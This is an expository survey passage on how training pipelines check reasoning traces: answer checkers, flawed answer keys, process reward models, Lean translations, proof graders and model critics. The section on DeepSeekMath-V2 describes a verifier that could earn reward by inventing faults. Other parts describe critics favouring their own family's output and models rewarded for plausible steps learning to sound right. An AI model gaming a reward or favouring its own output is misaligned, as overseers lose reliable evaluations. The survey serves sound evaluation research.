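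They also tested the prediction. Qwen3-8B made up to eight attempts at each problem, and three mathematics PhDs reviewed 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups. The reviewers rejected 28% of solutions when the first two attempts included both a pass and a failure, 35% when the first pass came on the third or fourth attempt, and 49% when it came between the fifth and eighth. These rejection rates are too high to come from answer matching alone. The study's grading prompt told model judges to fail right answers with unsound reasoning, and the human reviewers probably applied a similar standard. The theory predicts the rise in rejections, but part of it may come from faulty reasoning on harder problems.

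More attempts per problem can therefore yield more training data without producing a better student. When Rao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of accepted and rejected attempts, going from two attempts per problem to sixteen increased the number of pairs from 5,246 to 16,241, but the average score on five tests fell from 21.7 to 20.7. False acceptances are one possible reason. Another is that a correct solution found only after many attempts is unlike what the model normally writes, and so is harder for it to learn from.

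### Wrong and incomplete answer keys

All of this assumes that the reference answer is correct. In Huang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o labeled whether each answer matched the key, so an error in the key would not lower the checker's score.

Answer keys can be incomplete as well as wrong. One problem in Rao and colleagues' data defines *a* as the integer part of √2 and *b* as the decimal part, and asks for both *a* and 1/*b*. The key gives only √2 + 1, which is 1/*b*. A checker using this key might reject a complete answer and accept one that omits *a*.

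Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found such errors in a dataset that other researchers had built from a model's supposedly wrong answers. Eight of the first 20 answers they inspected were right. They had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem and compared the supposedly wrong answers with these lists. The keys were incomplete for 9.0% of the problems. Altogether, they removed 16.4% of the answers as right or too doubtful to count as wrong, because the key or the equivalence check had failed.

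Errors are more common in reference answers that take expertise to write. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of human-written questions and matching database queries. One author proposed corrections, another checked them, and 372 examples (62%) needed correcting. Models trained by reinforcement learning on the original examples were 5 to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

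If the answer key is wrong, the checker rejects correct answers and accepts only answers that match the error. The damage depends on whether the model writing the trace has seen the key. A solver that hasn't seen it will rarely produce the same wrong answer unless the mistake is a common one, so the pipeline usually just loses the problem. A thinker that has seen it may write a convincing argument for the wrong answer, which the checker then accepts. Methods that show the model the answer, such as STaR's hints, are therefore more vulnerable to wrong keys than plain sampling.

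### References and tests written by models

Models can write an answer key when no human has, but then the solver and the author of the key may make the same mistake. Project Loong, from the open-source group CAMEL-AI, depends on their mistakes being different. Huang, Rishabh and colleagues (2025), in *Loong*, start from 8,729 questions with checked answers in twelve subjects, including chemistry, finance and logic. The system then works as follows:

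1. A generator model reads some of these questions and writes new ones, each with a program that calculates the answer.
2. The system runs the program and stores its output as the reference.
3. The model in training solves the new question in ordinary language.
4. A checker compares the two answers, and only a match earns a reward.

CAMEL-AI's *Loong* (2025), which announced the project, warns that "a lot of synthetic answers will still be wrong". The developers rely on the fourth step to remove these. They argue that an answer is very likely right if a program and a written solution reach it independently. They acknowledge that both can reach the same wrong answer, but expect this to be rare because the two methods are so different.

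The methods calculate differently, but both depend on how a model reads the question. Take the price of 50 that rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. A model that applies both percentages to the original price will write a program that computes 50 + 10 − 10, which runs without error and returns 50. A solver with the same misconception also answers 50, so the wrong answer passes.

Even a few shared mistakes make matching answers less reliable. Suppose the program is right 80% of the time and the solver 50%, independently, and that when both are wrong, their answers match 1% of the time. Then 99.8% of the matching answers are right. If 5% of the questions lead both to the same wrong answer, and the original rates hold for the rest, that share falls to 88%.

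Sampling more solutions doesn't help with those questions, since the extra solutions contain the same mistake. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that repeated sampling in general reduces random variation but not shared systematic error. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) raises the same worry about economic theory, where a false lemma would go undetected if both the proposing and the checking model accept it. Using a model from another family to write the reference should help, but only to the extent that its systematic errors differ.

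A majority vote among the solver's own attempts is an even weaker reference. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which the majority answer was wrong on 25.9% of MATH-500 problems and 73.3% of AIME 2024 problems. In another study, only 37% of majority answers were right at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong attempts didn't match the wrong majority answer and were correctly rejected. A pipeline that trains only on accepted traces gains little from these rejections, because when the majority is wrong, every trace it accepts has a wrong final answer.

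Another common fault of tests written by models is that they reject everything. In *VerifierBench* (2026), models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. Checkers that rejected every test case, good or bad, caused between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's false rejections. Gupta and Joshi also cite an audit in which 61.9% of model-written replacement tests for programming tasks were defective and rejected the reference solution. A developer can easily catch this fault by running the checker on one solution known to be right. A test that accepts wrong programs is harder to catch, because the developer needs to find a wrong program that the test accepts.

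### What filtering removes

Even a perfect checker changes which problems the student is trained on. With the 5% and 1% error rates used earlier, if the solver is right half the time, sixteen attempts at a problem yield 7.7 accepted traces on average. If it is right 2% of the time, they yield only 0.5, and about 63% of these harder problems have no accepted trace.

Because of this imbalance, the dataset's overall accuracy overstates its accuracy on the harder problems. If half of the problems are easier and half are harder, and the developer keeps every accepted trace, 97% of the traces have right answers. Keeping at most one trace per problem gives the harder problems more weight, but it lowers the share of right answers to 90%, because a third of the accepted traces for harder problems have wrong answers. A developer who wants more hard problems in the dataset has to accept more errors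 or use a stricter checker.

The selection often begins before any solver makes an attempt. Huang, Rishabh and colleagues chose seed questions that code can solve, and in several subjects they kept a question only if a model's program reproduced the known answer. In medicine they started with 1,192 questions. The programs ran successfully for 1,117 and matched the key for 916. Some of the 201 mismatches may have come from errors in the key, and it was right to remove those questions. In the other cases the model was presumably wrong, and a student might learn most from those questions. The developer can't distinguish the two cases from the mismatch alone.

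Filters also select for the form of an answer. Rule-based checkers rejected 42 to 65% of right answers in general science, so the same filter keeps relatively more mathematics than science, whatever the quality of the reasoning. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a checker rejected every answer in English during reinforcement learning, and a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. If a checker rejects every answer in some subject, a model trained by reinforcement learning gets no useful signal from that subject, and a pipeline that filters stored traces keeps no traces from it.

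The largest group of questions that answer checking excludes is those without a short answer, such as questions that ask for a proof or a legal argument. Developers can sometimes rewrite such a task so that it ends in a number or a choice, but this changes what the student practises. For example, a question that asks for a proof that a sum is always even becomes a question about the value of one such sum, which the student can answer by adding. Questions with several valid answers are also hard to check, and Loong removed examples with more than one valid output from its graph theory problems. These losses may partly explain why Guha and colleagues saw no clear benefit from filtering their traces by answer.

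## Correct answers with faulty steps, and checks that examine the steps

Striking out the 6 on the top and bottom of 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct. But the method is invalid, since it also turns 36/64 into 3/4 when the right answer is 9/16. Leaving aside trivial cases such as 10/20, it works for only four two-digit fractions smaller than 1. In a foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger retells a story about a lecturer who reduced 16/64 this way in front of engineering students, and more than a minute and a half passed without a comment.

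A solver that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6s will pass an answer checker, which only compares 1/4 with the key. If the solver struck out digits in every fraction, the checker would discard nearly all of its attempts and keep the few where the trick happens to work. Every trace left in the training set would have a right answer but teach a false rule.

### How often right answers come with faulty steps

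In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made an early measurement of how often solutions with right answers contain major mistakes. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and grade-school math problems from GSM8K to compare outcome supervision, which uses only the final answer, with process supervision, which also covers the steps. Their outcome method was essentially the STaR loop. Their process methods included imitating human-written solutions and using a reward model (a model that scores solutions) trained on human judgments of each step. Human raters then checked the right-answer solutions for major mistakes, covering 200 problems for each model.

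| Training | How the system chose among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Reinforcement learning on answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Imitation of human solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
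| Imitation of human solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |

With majority voting, the two kinds of training gave almost the same share of wrong answers, but outcome supervision produced more faulty steps in solutions with correct answers. The size of the difference is uncertain. The lower end of each range includes only faults that both raters found, and the upper end includes faults that either rater found.

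The reward model trained only on answers did surprisingly well at removing faulty steps. Its scores agreed more closely with human judgments of the steps than with the answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to GSM8K.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) annotated right-answer solutions by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, from GSM8K up to olympiad problems, and found that faulty steps were more common on harder problems. But many such faults may leave the argument valid. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined 237 solutions to difficult physics questions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (16%) contained a false step, but only two of those 24 lacked a valid argument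 for the answer. In the other 22, the model had repaired the error or made it while exploring, the false claim was incidental, or the conclusion held despite a numerical or algebraic slip.

In one of the two real failures, the model had to decide whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. It answered "down" because the amplitude falls. The answer is correct, but the frequency falls because the mute adds mass.

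The problem also exists outside mathematics. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about supplied texts, 49.5% of the traces with at least one step unfaithful to the text still reached the right answer. An answer checker would therefore have passed about half of these faulty traces. This percentage isn't comparable with the figures above, which are shares of right answers.

### Word problems that a program can check step by step

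Human raters disagree partly because ordinary prose can be interpreted in different ways. Puduppully and colleagues avoided this by using iGSM, a synthetic counterpart of GSM8K. A program writes each problem and records how its quantities depend on one another. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine). The number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in each manatee, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The task is to find how many organs the salt marsh has.

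All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. The marsh has 21 manatees. Each has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which becomes 16, so the total number of manatee organs is 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14. The problem also contains a sentence about walruses that the solution does not need.

Traces have a fixed form, in which each sentence names one quantity, gives it a letter and calculates it. A program can therefore parse the trace and check four things:

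1. The trace defines every letter before using it.
2. Each definition uses exactly the inputs that the stored record prescribes.
3. The arithmetic is right, modulo 23.
4. The trace ends by defining the quantity that the question asks for.

The second check compares which quantities a trace uses rather than their values. In the example, the number of manatees and the number of salivary glands are both 21. A trace that adds the number of manatees, instead of the number of salivary glands, to the number of ilea gets the right total but fails the check.

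This checker can still pass faulty traces because it doesn't check how a step combines its inputs. In one trace, the model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones in each lizard, and the number of lizards by the bones in each crocodile. It used the right quantities and its arithmetic was correct, so the trace passed with an answer of 22 instead of 20. On the largest problems, 109 of the 1,735 traces that passed had wrong answers.

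Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. They trained the main model only on valid traces with no unnecessary steps, then tested it on 4,096 problems of each size, including sizes larger than any in training.

| Operations in the problem | Right answers | Right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
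| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

Of the 2,376 correct answers, 750 had invalid traces (last row). Of these, 366 had faults visible in the trace itself, and nearly all of those failed to parse. One trace used a capital U when it had defined only a lowercase u, which a lenient reader would probably forgive. The other 384, just over half, parsed and contained no arithmetic errors. Their faults appeared only when the program compared the traces with the problem.

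In 377 of those 384 traces, a step used the wrong inputs. The answer was still correct in 234 cases because the mistake left the value unchanged, and in 119 because a later step multiplied the wrong value by zero. Such coincidences are probably more common in iGSM than in ordinary mathematics, because iGSM has only 23 possible values and about 15% of its answers are zero. The 31.6% figure is therefore a poor guide to the rate in other models. The trend is more worrying, because a developer who inspected traces only for familiar problem sizes would have found almost nothing wrong. Training for twice as long barely changed the result.

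### Useful traces that are not valid

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. In some runs, they replaced each trace with one from an unrelated problem. In others, they shuffled together the tokens of each trace's opening sentences and left the rest intact. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
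|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| From other problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None (answer only) | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The model trained on swapped traces answered 82% of problems of familiar sizes correctly without ever writing a valid trace. On a problem about a shark's bones, it wrote three lines about canned peas and broth, then gave the right answer. The model trained without traces scored 88%, so the swapped traces evidently contributed nothing. Most of these problems are short enough for the model to solve without written working. On problems with 15 operations, the model trained on swapped traces scored only 20%, not far above the about 15% it could get by always answering zero.

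With 30% of the sentences in its traces shuffled, the model solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as the model without traces. None of its traces passed the checker either, but the design nearly guarantees this because a shuffled block can't parse. The block still contains the values, and the later sentences still contain real calculation. Shuffling 10% barely affected accuracy at any size.

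A trace can also make a model seem to plan more than it does. Earlier researchers had taken the short traces of iGSM models as a sign of planning, because the models seemed to select only the quantities they needed. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its traces for 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the main model. When they changed the question in some problems but kept the rest of the text, the main model sometimes continued calculating towards the quantity that the original question asked for. On 20-operation problems, the share of correct solutions that contained unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%.

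Because Puduppully and colleagues used small models and synthetic problems, they don't extrapolate to frontier systems. An invalid trace also doesn't prove that the model did no useful reasoning internally, and the experiments did not measure whether a trace records the computation behind the answer. The result relevant to training data is narrower and fairly secure. A right answer is weaker evidence of a valid trace when the problem is harder than those the model trained on.

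### Reward models that score each step

Most traces have no stored record to compare them with. A process reward model instead takes the problem $x$ and the steps so far, $z_1, \dots, z_t$, and estimates the probability that step $z_t$ is correct. A pipeline can then reject a trace if any step scores too low.

The estimate depends on the labels the reward model learned from. Human labels are expensive, so developers often use Monte Carlo estimation. A model writes $K$ continuations from the step, and a program compares their answers $a_k$ with the reference $a^*$. The label is either the share of continuations that succeed or, more leniently, a yes if any of them does:

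$$\hat y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[a_k = a^*] \qquad\qquad \hat y_{\text{hard}} = \max_k \mathbf{1}[a_k = a^*]$$

Both formulas measure the chance of reaching the right answer from a step, not whether the step is valid. Once a step cancels the sixes in 16/64, a continuation only has to report 1/4, so the false step gets the highest score. A wrong step can also pass because a continuation corrects the mistake. Conversely, a valid step in a hard problem may not lead to the right answer because the model fails later. If each continuation has an independent 10% chance of success, all eight fail 43% of the time.

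In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared such labels with human ones. They used seven Qwen models to write the continuations and found agreement of only 61 to 67%, with larger models doing no better. When another model removed successes that depended on a later correction, agreement rose to 67 to 71%.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on three kinds of labels and tested them in two ways. In ProcessBench, a reward model must identify the first faulty step in a solution, and it scores well only if it both finds faults and accepts valid solutions. In the other test, the reward model picks the best of eight solutions and gets credit if the answer is right.

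| Source of labels | Training examples | Finding faulty steps | Picking right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| A model's judgment | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human annotation | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The ranking of the three reward models reverses between the tests, so a developer who chose the one best at picking right answers would have chosen the worst at finding faults. The differences in the last column are small, though, and a plain majority vote (66.2) beat all three.

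Solutions with right answers and faulty steps are the hardest cases, and an answer checker can't catch them at all. Math-Shepherd, an early reward model trained on Monte Carlo labels, found the faulty step in 14.7% of 259 such solutions to olympiad problems from Omni-MATH, and the model trained on human labels found it in 28.2%. Zhang and colleagues then trained their final reward models only on examples where Monte Carlo estimation and a model judge agreed on the location of the error. These models found the faulty step in 56.0% of the solutions with 7 billion parameters and 64.5% with 72 billion.

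A reward model's errors also accumulate over long traces. If it wrongly rejects 2% of valid steps, independently of one another, and one rejected step is enough to reject a trace, it will reject about a third of valid twenty-step traces. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a developer trains a model on these scores, rewarding steps that only look plausible can teach the model to sound right while becoming less reliable.

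### What Lean guarantees

Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a small program checks that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. If Lean accepts a proof with no gaps and no added assumptions, the formal statement is a theorem. No other check in this field gives a comparable guarantee. But a person or, more often, a model has to translate the problem into Lean, and the guarantee doesn't cover whether the translation matches the original problem.

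*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the statement that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One plausible translation omits the requirement that the set be nonempty. That version is false, so Lean would accept no proof of it, and a pipeline would only lose the problem. Another translation swaps "there is" and "for every", so it states only that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as high. This is trivial because the same point will do, and Lean would accept a proof of it even though it is not the intended statement.

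Even experts make such mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated the main results of 50 research papers into formal statements by hand over ten months and reviewed every one. AI audits then found errors in the translations for 11 papers. In seven other papers, the audits found that the published theorem itself lacked assumptions, most of them trivial. Browning and colleagues fixed the errors before release, and by October 2026 AI systems had produced formal proofs for 40 of the 50. They also report that FormalConjectures, a larger collection of 3,604 statements, needed 511 corrections. School problems are easier to state, so translations of them should have a lower error rate.

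*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes a test that catches some bad translations. If a problem has only one answer but Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the formal statement must be wrong. The test flagged 1.8% of problems translated by GPT-5.6 Sol and 5.4% of statements by open-weight models. Lean accepted at least one answer for 46% of the open-weight models' statements, so nearly 12% of these apparent successes were unsound. The true share may be higher, because a statement can be wrong without allowing two answers.

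A second mismatch, which matters more for reasoning traces, is that the formal proof may be correct while the written trace is not. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$. The proof factored the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, but the correct factorisation is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors instead, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but a pipeline that kept the written proof because Lean accepted the formal version would teach the student a false factorisation.

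Bastounis and colleagues found subtler differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. One bound in the written paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean result needs five. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and the Lean code establishes the theorem either way, but it doesn't certify each written lemma.

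Translation into Lean is least faithful for incorrect steps, which are the steps a check most needs to catch. In an evaluation of *LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates students' proofs, experts judged the translations unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Often, a student's small error, such as a missing matrix transpose, stopped the Lean code from compiling, so the system repaired the error despite an instruction to preserve it. A developer can avoid mismatches between prose and Lean by training a model on the Lean proof itself, but the model then learns to write Lean instead of prose.

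### Grading the proof grader

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to grade proofs in ordinary language without a reference solution. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. The verifier, as they call the grader, then trained by reinforcement learning to list the faults in a proof and predict its score. If the human score is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, the reward is

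$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

provided the output has the right format. The trouble is that a verifier can earn the full reward for a flawed proof by inventing a fault, as long as the score is right. It has the same weakness as an answer checker, since a correct verdict can rest on false reasons.

Shao and colleagues therefore had mathematicians grade the verifier's analyses too, and used those grades to train a meta-verifier. It judges whether the reported faults exist and justify the score, and the verifier's reward became the product

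$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

so an invented fault now costs the verifier reward even when its score is right. The average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss in the accuracy of its scores. The meta-verifier itself measured that rise, after supplying the reward during training, so part of it may reflect the meta-verifier's own tastes.

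As the model writing the proofs improved, its errors became harder for people to find, and Shao and colleagues automated the labelling:

1. The verifier analyses each proof several times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks it several times, and a majority decides whether the fault is real.
3. If enough analyses with the lowest score survive this check, the proof gets that score.
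4. If no analysis finds a legitimate fault, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to human experts or out of the dataset.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels completely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments, but give no agreement rate.

For the hardest problems, the system kept revising a pool of proofs until one passed 64 separate analyses or 16 rounds had gone by. Because the analyses all come from one model, a flaw that it can't recognise will pass all 64, whereas the chance of this would be negligible if each analysis independently missed the flaw half the time. Revising until every analysis passes also favours proofs with flaws the model can't recognise. If each analysis independently had a 2% chance of a false alarm, only 27% of valid proofs would pass.

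The best evidence for the system comes from mathematicians who graded its highest-scoring proofs. They judged that it fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human scored 90. Shao and colleagues add that its proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 analyses, while on the others the model usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. These results strongly support the grader on competition mathematics, but a developer would need new expert grades before trusting a similar grader in law or medicine.

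### What a clean audit shows

People can also read a random sample of the finished traces. Suppose a share $q$ of all traces is faulty. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen traces contain no fault is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 traces with no faults, the limit is about 1%. To lower it to 0.1%, the auditors would have to read about 3,000 traces and find no faults.

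The limit applies to the dataset as a whole. If a tenth of the traces concern hard problems, a random sample of 300 contains about 30 such traces, and the limit for hard problems is nearly 10%. Faulty steps are more common in these traces, so a developer should sample them separately.

The calculation also assumes that auditors notice every fault. If they catch only half, the limit for 300 traces doubles to about 2%. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a physics trace contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step first went wrong. Having two people read each trace would help, though they may both miss the same faults.

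Auditing a sample doesn't locate the faulty traces outside it. In a dataset the size of ReasonMed, which has about 370,000 examples, a 1% fault rate would leave about 3,700 faulty traces in place.

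## How reliable a model is as a critic

Auditors can read a few hundred traces, but a large dataset holds hundreds of thousands. A model has to judge the rest wherever there is no formal proof to check, so the data's quality depends on how often that model misses a fault or marks a valid step as wrong.

### Finding the first error

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, built a widely used test of this skill. They collected 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems by twelve open models, and experts with doctoral-level training marked the first faulty step in each. A critic reads the problem and the solution, then returns the position of that step, or −1 if every step is right. Let $a_f$ be its accuracy on faulty solutions and $a_c$ its accuracy on correct ones. The score is their harmonic mean:

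$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_f\,a_c}{a_f + a_c}$$

A critic that approves everything scores 0. One that is right on 90% of the correct solutions but only 30% of the faulty ones scores 45, although the plain average of the two percentages is 60.

In one test case, the problem is to find a whole number *n* from 0 to 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then relies on the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), whose two sides have opposite signs. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, caught the mistake by trying θ = 30°.

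In 2024, GPT-4o scored 61.9 on the whole test and OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9. Critics did worse on harder problems. GPT-4o scored 79.2 on grade-school problems but only 53.5 on the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH. Critics are also needed most on hard problems, because checking only the final answer misses more faulty steps there. Among solutions with right answers, 3.5% had a faulty step in the grade-school set, compared with 51.8% in Omni-MATH.

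The test also leaves out the most debatable solutions, which a critic in a pipeline still has to judge. Zheng and colleagues had up to five experts look for the first error in each solution, and discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed on where it was.

A more recent system, *VeryTrace* (2026), converts traces into a structured form before checking each step. On the grade-school part of ProcessBench, it accepted 9.7% of faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of correct ones. Among traces with right answers, a filter with these error rates would reduce the faulty share from 3.5% to 0.4%, or from 50% to 10%. Its error rates would probably be higher, though, on problems hard enough that half the traces with right answers are faulty.

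### Harder proofs and stronger solvers

ProcessBench has become a poor guide to how critics handle difficult work by strong models. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most of the problems require more than a short answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and human experts took over 500 hours to grade 1,860 steps in 200 of them. The table compares scores for finding the first error on ProcessBench and Hard2Verify.

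| Critic | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (a process reward model) | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| o1-mini | 87.9 | – |
| gpt-oss-120B | – | 60.6 |
| GPT-5 | – | 69.7 |

GPT-5 was the best of 29 critics. Its score rose to 75.7 when the prompt required a verdict on every step and a program picked out the first rejection. These results date from October 2025, and newer models probably do better. ReasonMed used Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 16.4, to verify and rank its medical traces, though it also gave the model the correct answer.

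A filter that discards whole traces doesn't need to locate errors exactly. GPT-5 scored 89.5 on the easier task of judging whether a solution is sound throughout, which corresponds to an average error rate of about 10% across sound and unsound solutions. This is accurate enough to improve a dataset considerably, but it falls far short of the guarantee that a formal proof provides.

Weak critics mostly fail by approving incorrect steps. Pandit and colleagues' scores for individual steps imply that Claude Sonnet 4 approved about 98% of the correct steps but missed 56% of the incorrect ones. GPT-4.1 missed 86%. The grading rules contribute to these figures because they also count a step as incorrect if it depends on an earlier mistake, so one missed error can lead to several wrong verdicts. But the examples also show real lapses. In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed an equality held in general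 after showing it at a single point, and the critic, the open model Seed-OSS-36B, accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

Pandit and colleagues also had the three frontier models judge their own solutions, and found that a model usually judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. They take this as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. But if 60% of the steps are correct, a critic that approves every step judges 60% of them correctly, so beating the solver's rate shows only that the critic does better than approving everything.

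### Judging research proposals

Researchers can reasonably disagree about whether a research plan is promising, but not about whether a mathematical identity is false. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark kept only the 92 pairs they labelled with strong confidence. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans.

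Fable 5's score on the 92 pairs has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points either way, so it is barely distinguishable from chance but well below the human estimate.

The labels in *TASTE* record expert preference. Nobody ran the proposals to see which would have produced better research, so a model could disagree with the experts and be right. Still, a developer who wants traces of good research reasoning usually has no better standard than expert opinion. If a critic agrees with experts 60% of the time when choosing between two traces, it picks the one they would reject 40% of the time.

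### Verdicts that come before the reasons

A critic usually writes out its checks before giving a verdict, but the checks can be superficial. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, examined Qwen3-8B's mistakes on ProcessBench. One solution simplified (*x* − 16 + 100) − 25 to *x* + 44 instead of *x* + 59. Qwen3-8B repeated the wrong expression without recalculating it and approved the step. It also rejected a correct calculation of a rectangle's area because of a quibble over which side was the length.

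Zhou and colleagues suspected that the model was already leaning towards a verdict before it discussed a step. To test this, they had critics check the same faulty solutions 16 times each. They kept the solutions that a critic sometimes approved entirely and sometimes rejected at the right step. They then recorded the critic's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents its internal activity, at the paragraph break just before it discussed the faulty step. Averaging these states over correct rejections (TR) and false acceptances (FA) gives a direction for strictness:

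$$d_{\text{strict}} = \bar h_{\text{TR}} - \bar h_{\text{FA}}$$

Adding this vector to the hidden state at each paragraph break made the critic catch more errors but also reject more correct solutions. A vector for leniency had the opposite effect. The critic's leaning is therefore at least partly present before it writes its reasons. Those reasons may still affect the verdict, but a detailed explanation is weak evidence that the critic checked the solution.

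Making a critic stricter can reduce the number of wrong solutions it accepts but increase the number of correct ones it rejects. In Stechly and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 was so strict that it rejected nearly every correct graph colouring. Zhou and colleagues reduced this trade-off by first estimating whether the whole solution was correct, then steering the critic towards leniency if it seemed correct and strictness if it didn't. With Qwen3-1.7B, this method scored 3.7 points higher on ProcessBench than a vote among several verdicts, and used a quarter of the computation. Surface features such as length and tone can also sway a verdict, and telltale wording was enough to sway TraceForge's undersized critic.

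### Favouring familiar reasoning

Self-preference is a critic's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from another source. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models could often distinguish their own summaries from those of other models and people. Among models fine-tuned to recognise their own text, those that became better at it also favoured that text more.

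For a pipeline, it matters most whether this tendency lets wrong traces through. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models as solvers and critics on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and general knowledge. They measured a critic's usefulness by what they call verifier gain:

$$\text{Gain} = \text{share of accepted answers that are right} - \text{share of all answers that are right}$$

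A critic's gain is the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the solver's overall accuracy. If a solver is right half the time and 70% of the answers the critic accepts are right, the gain is 20 points. Lu and colleagues confirmed that this gain predicts how much accuracy improves when the solver resamples until the critic accepts an answer. Gains were largest when the critic came from a different model family than the solver, and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Models that were better at solving problems tended, as critics, to accept more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

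This is fairly strong evidence for using a critic from another family, but self-preference isn't the only possible reason for the pattern. A strong model has less room to improve, and because it already gets most of the easy problems right, its remaining errors are likely to be on hard ones, where any critic would struggle. Lu and colleagues also suggest that some models already check their work while solving, so a second check by the same model adds less. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1 to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

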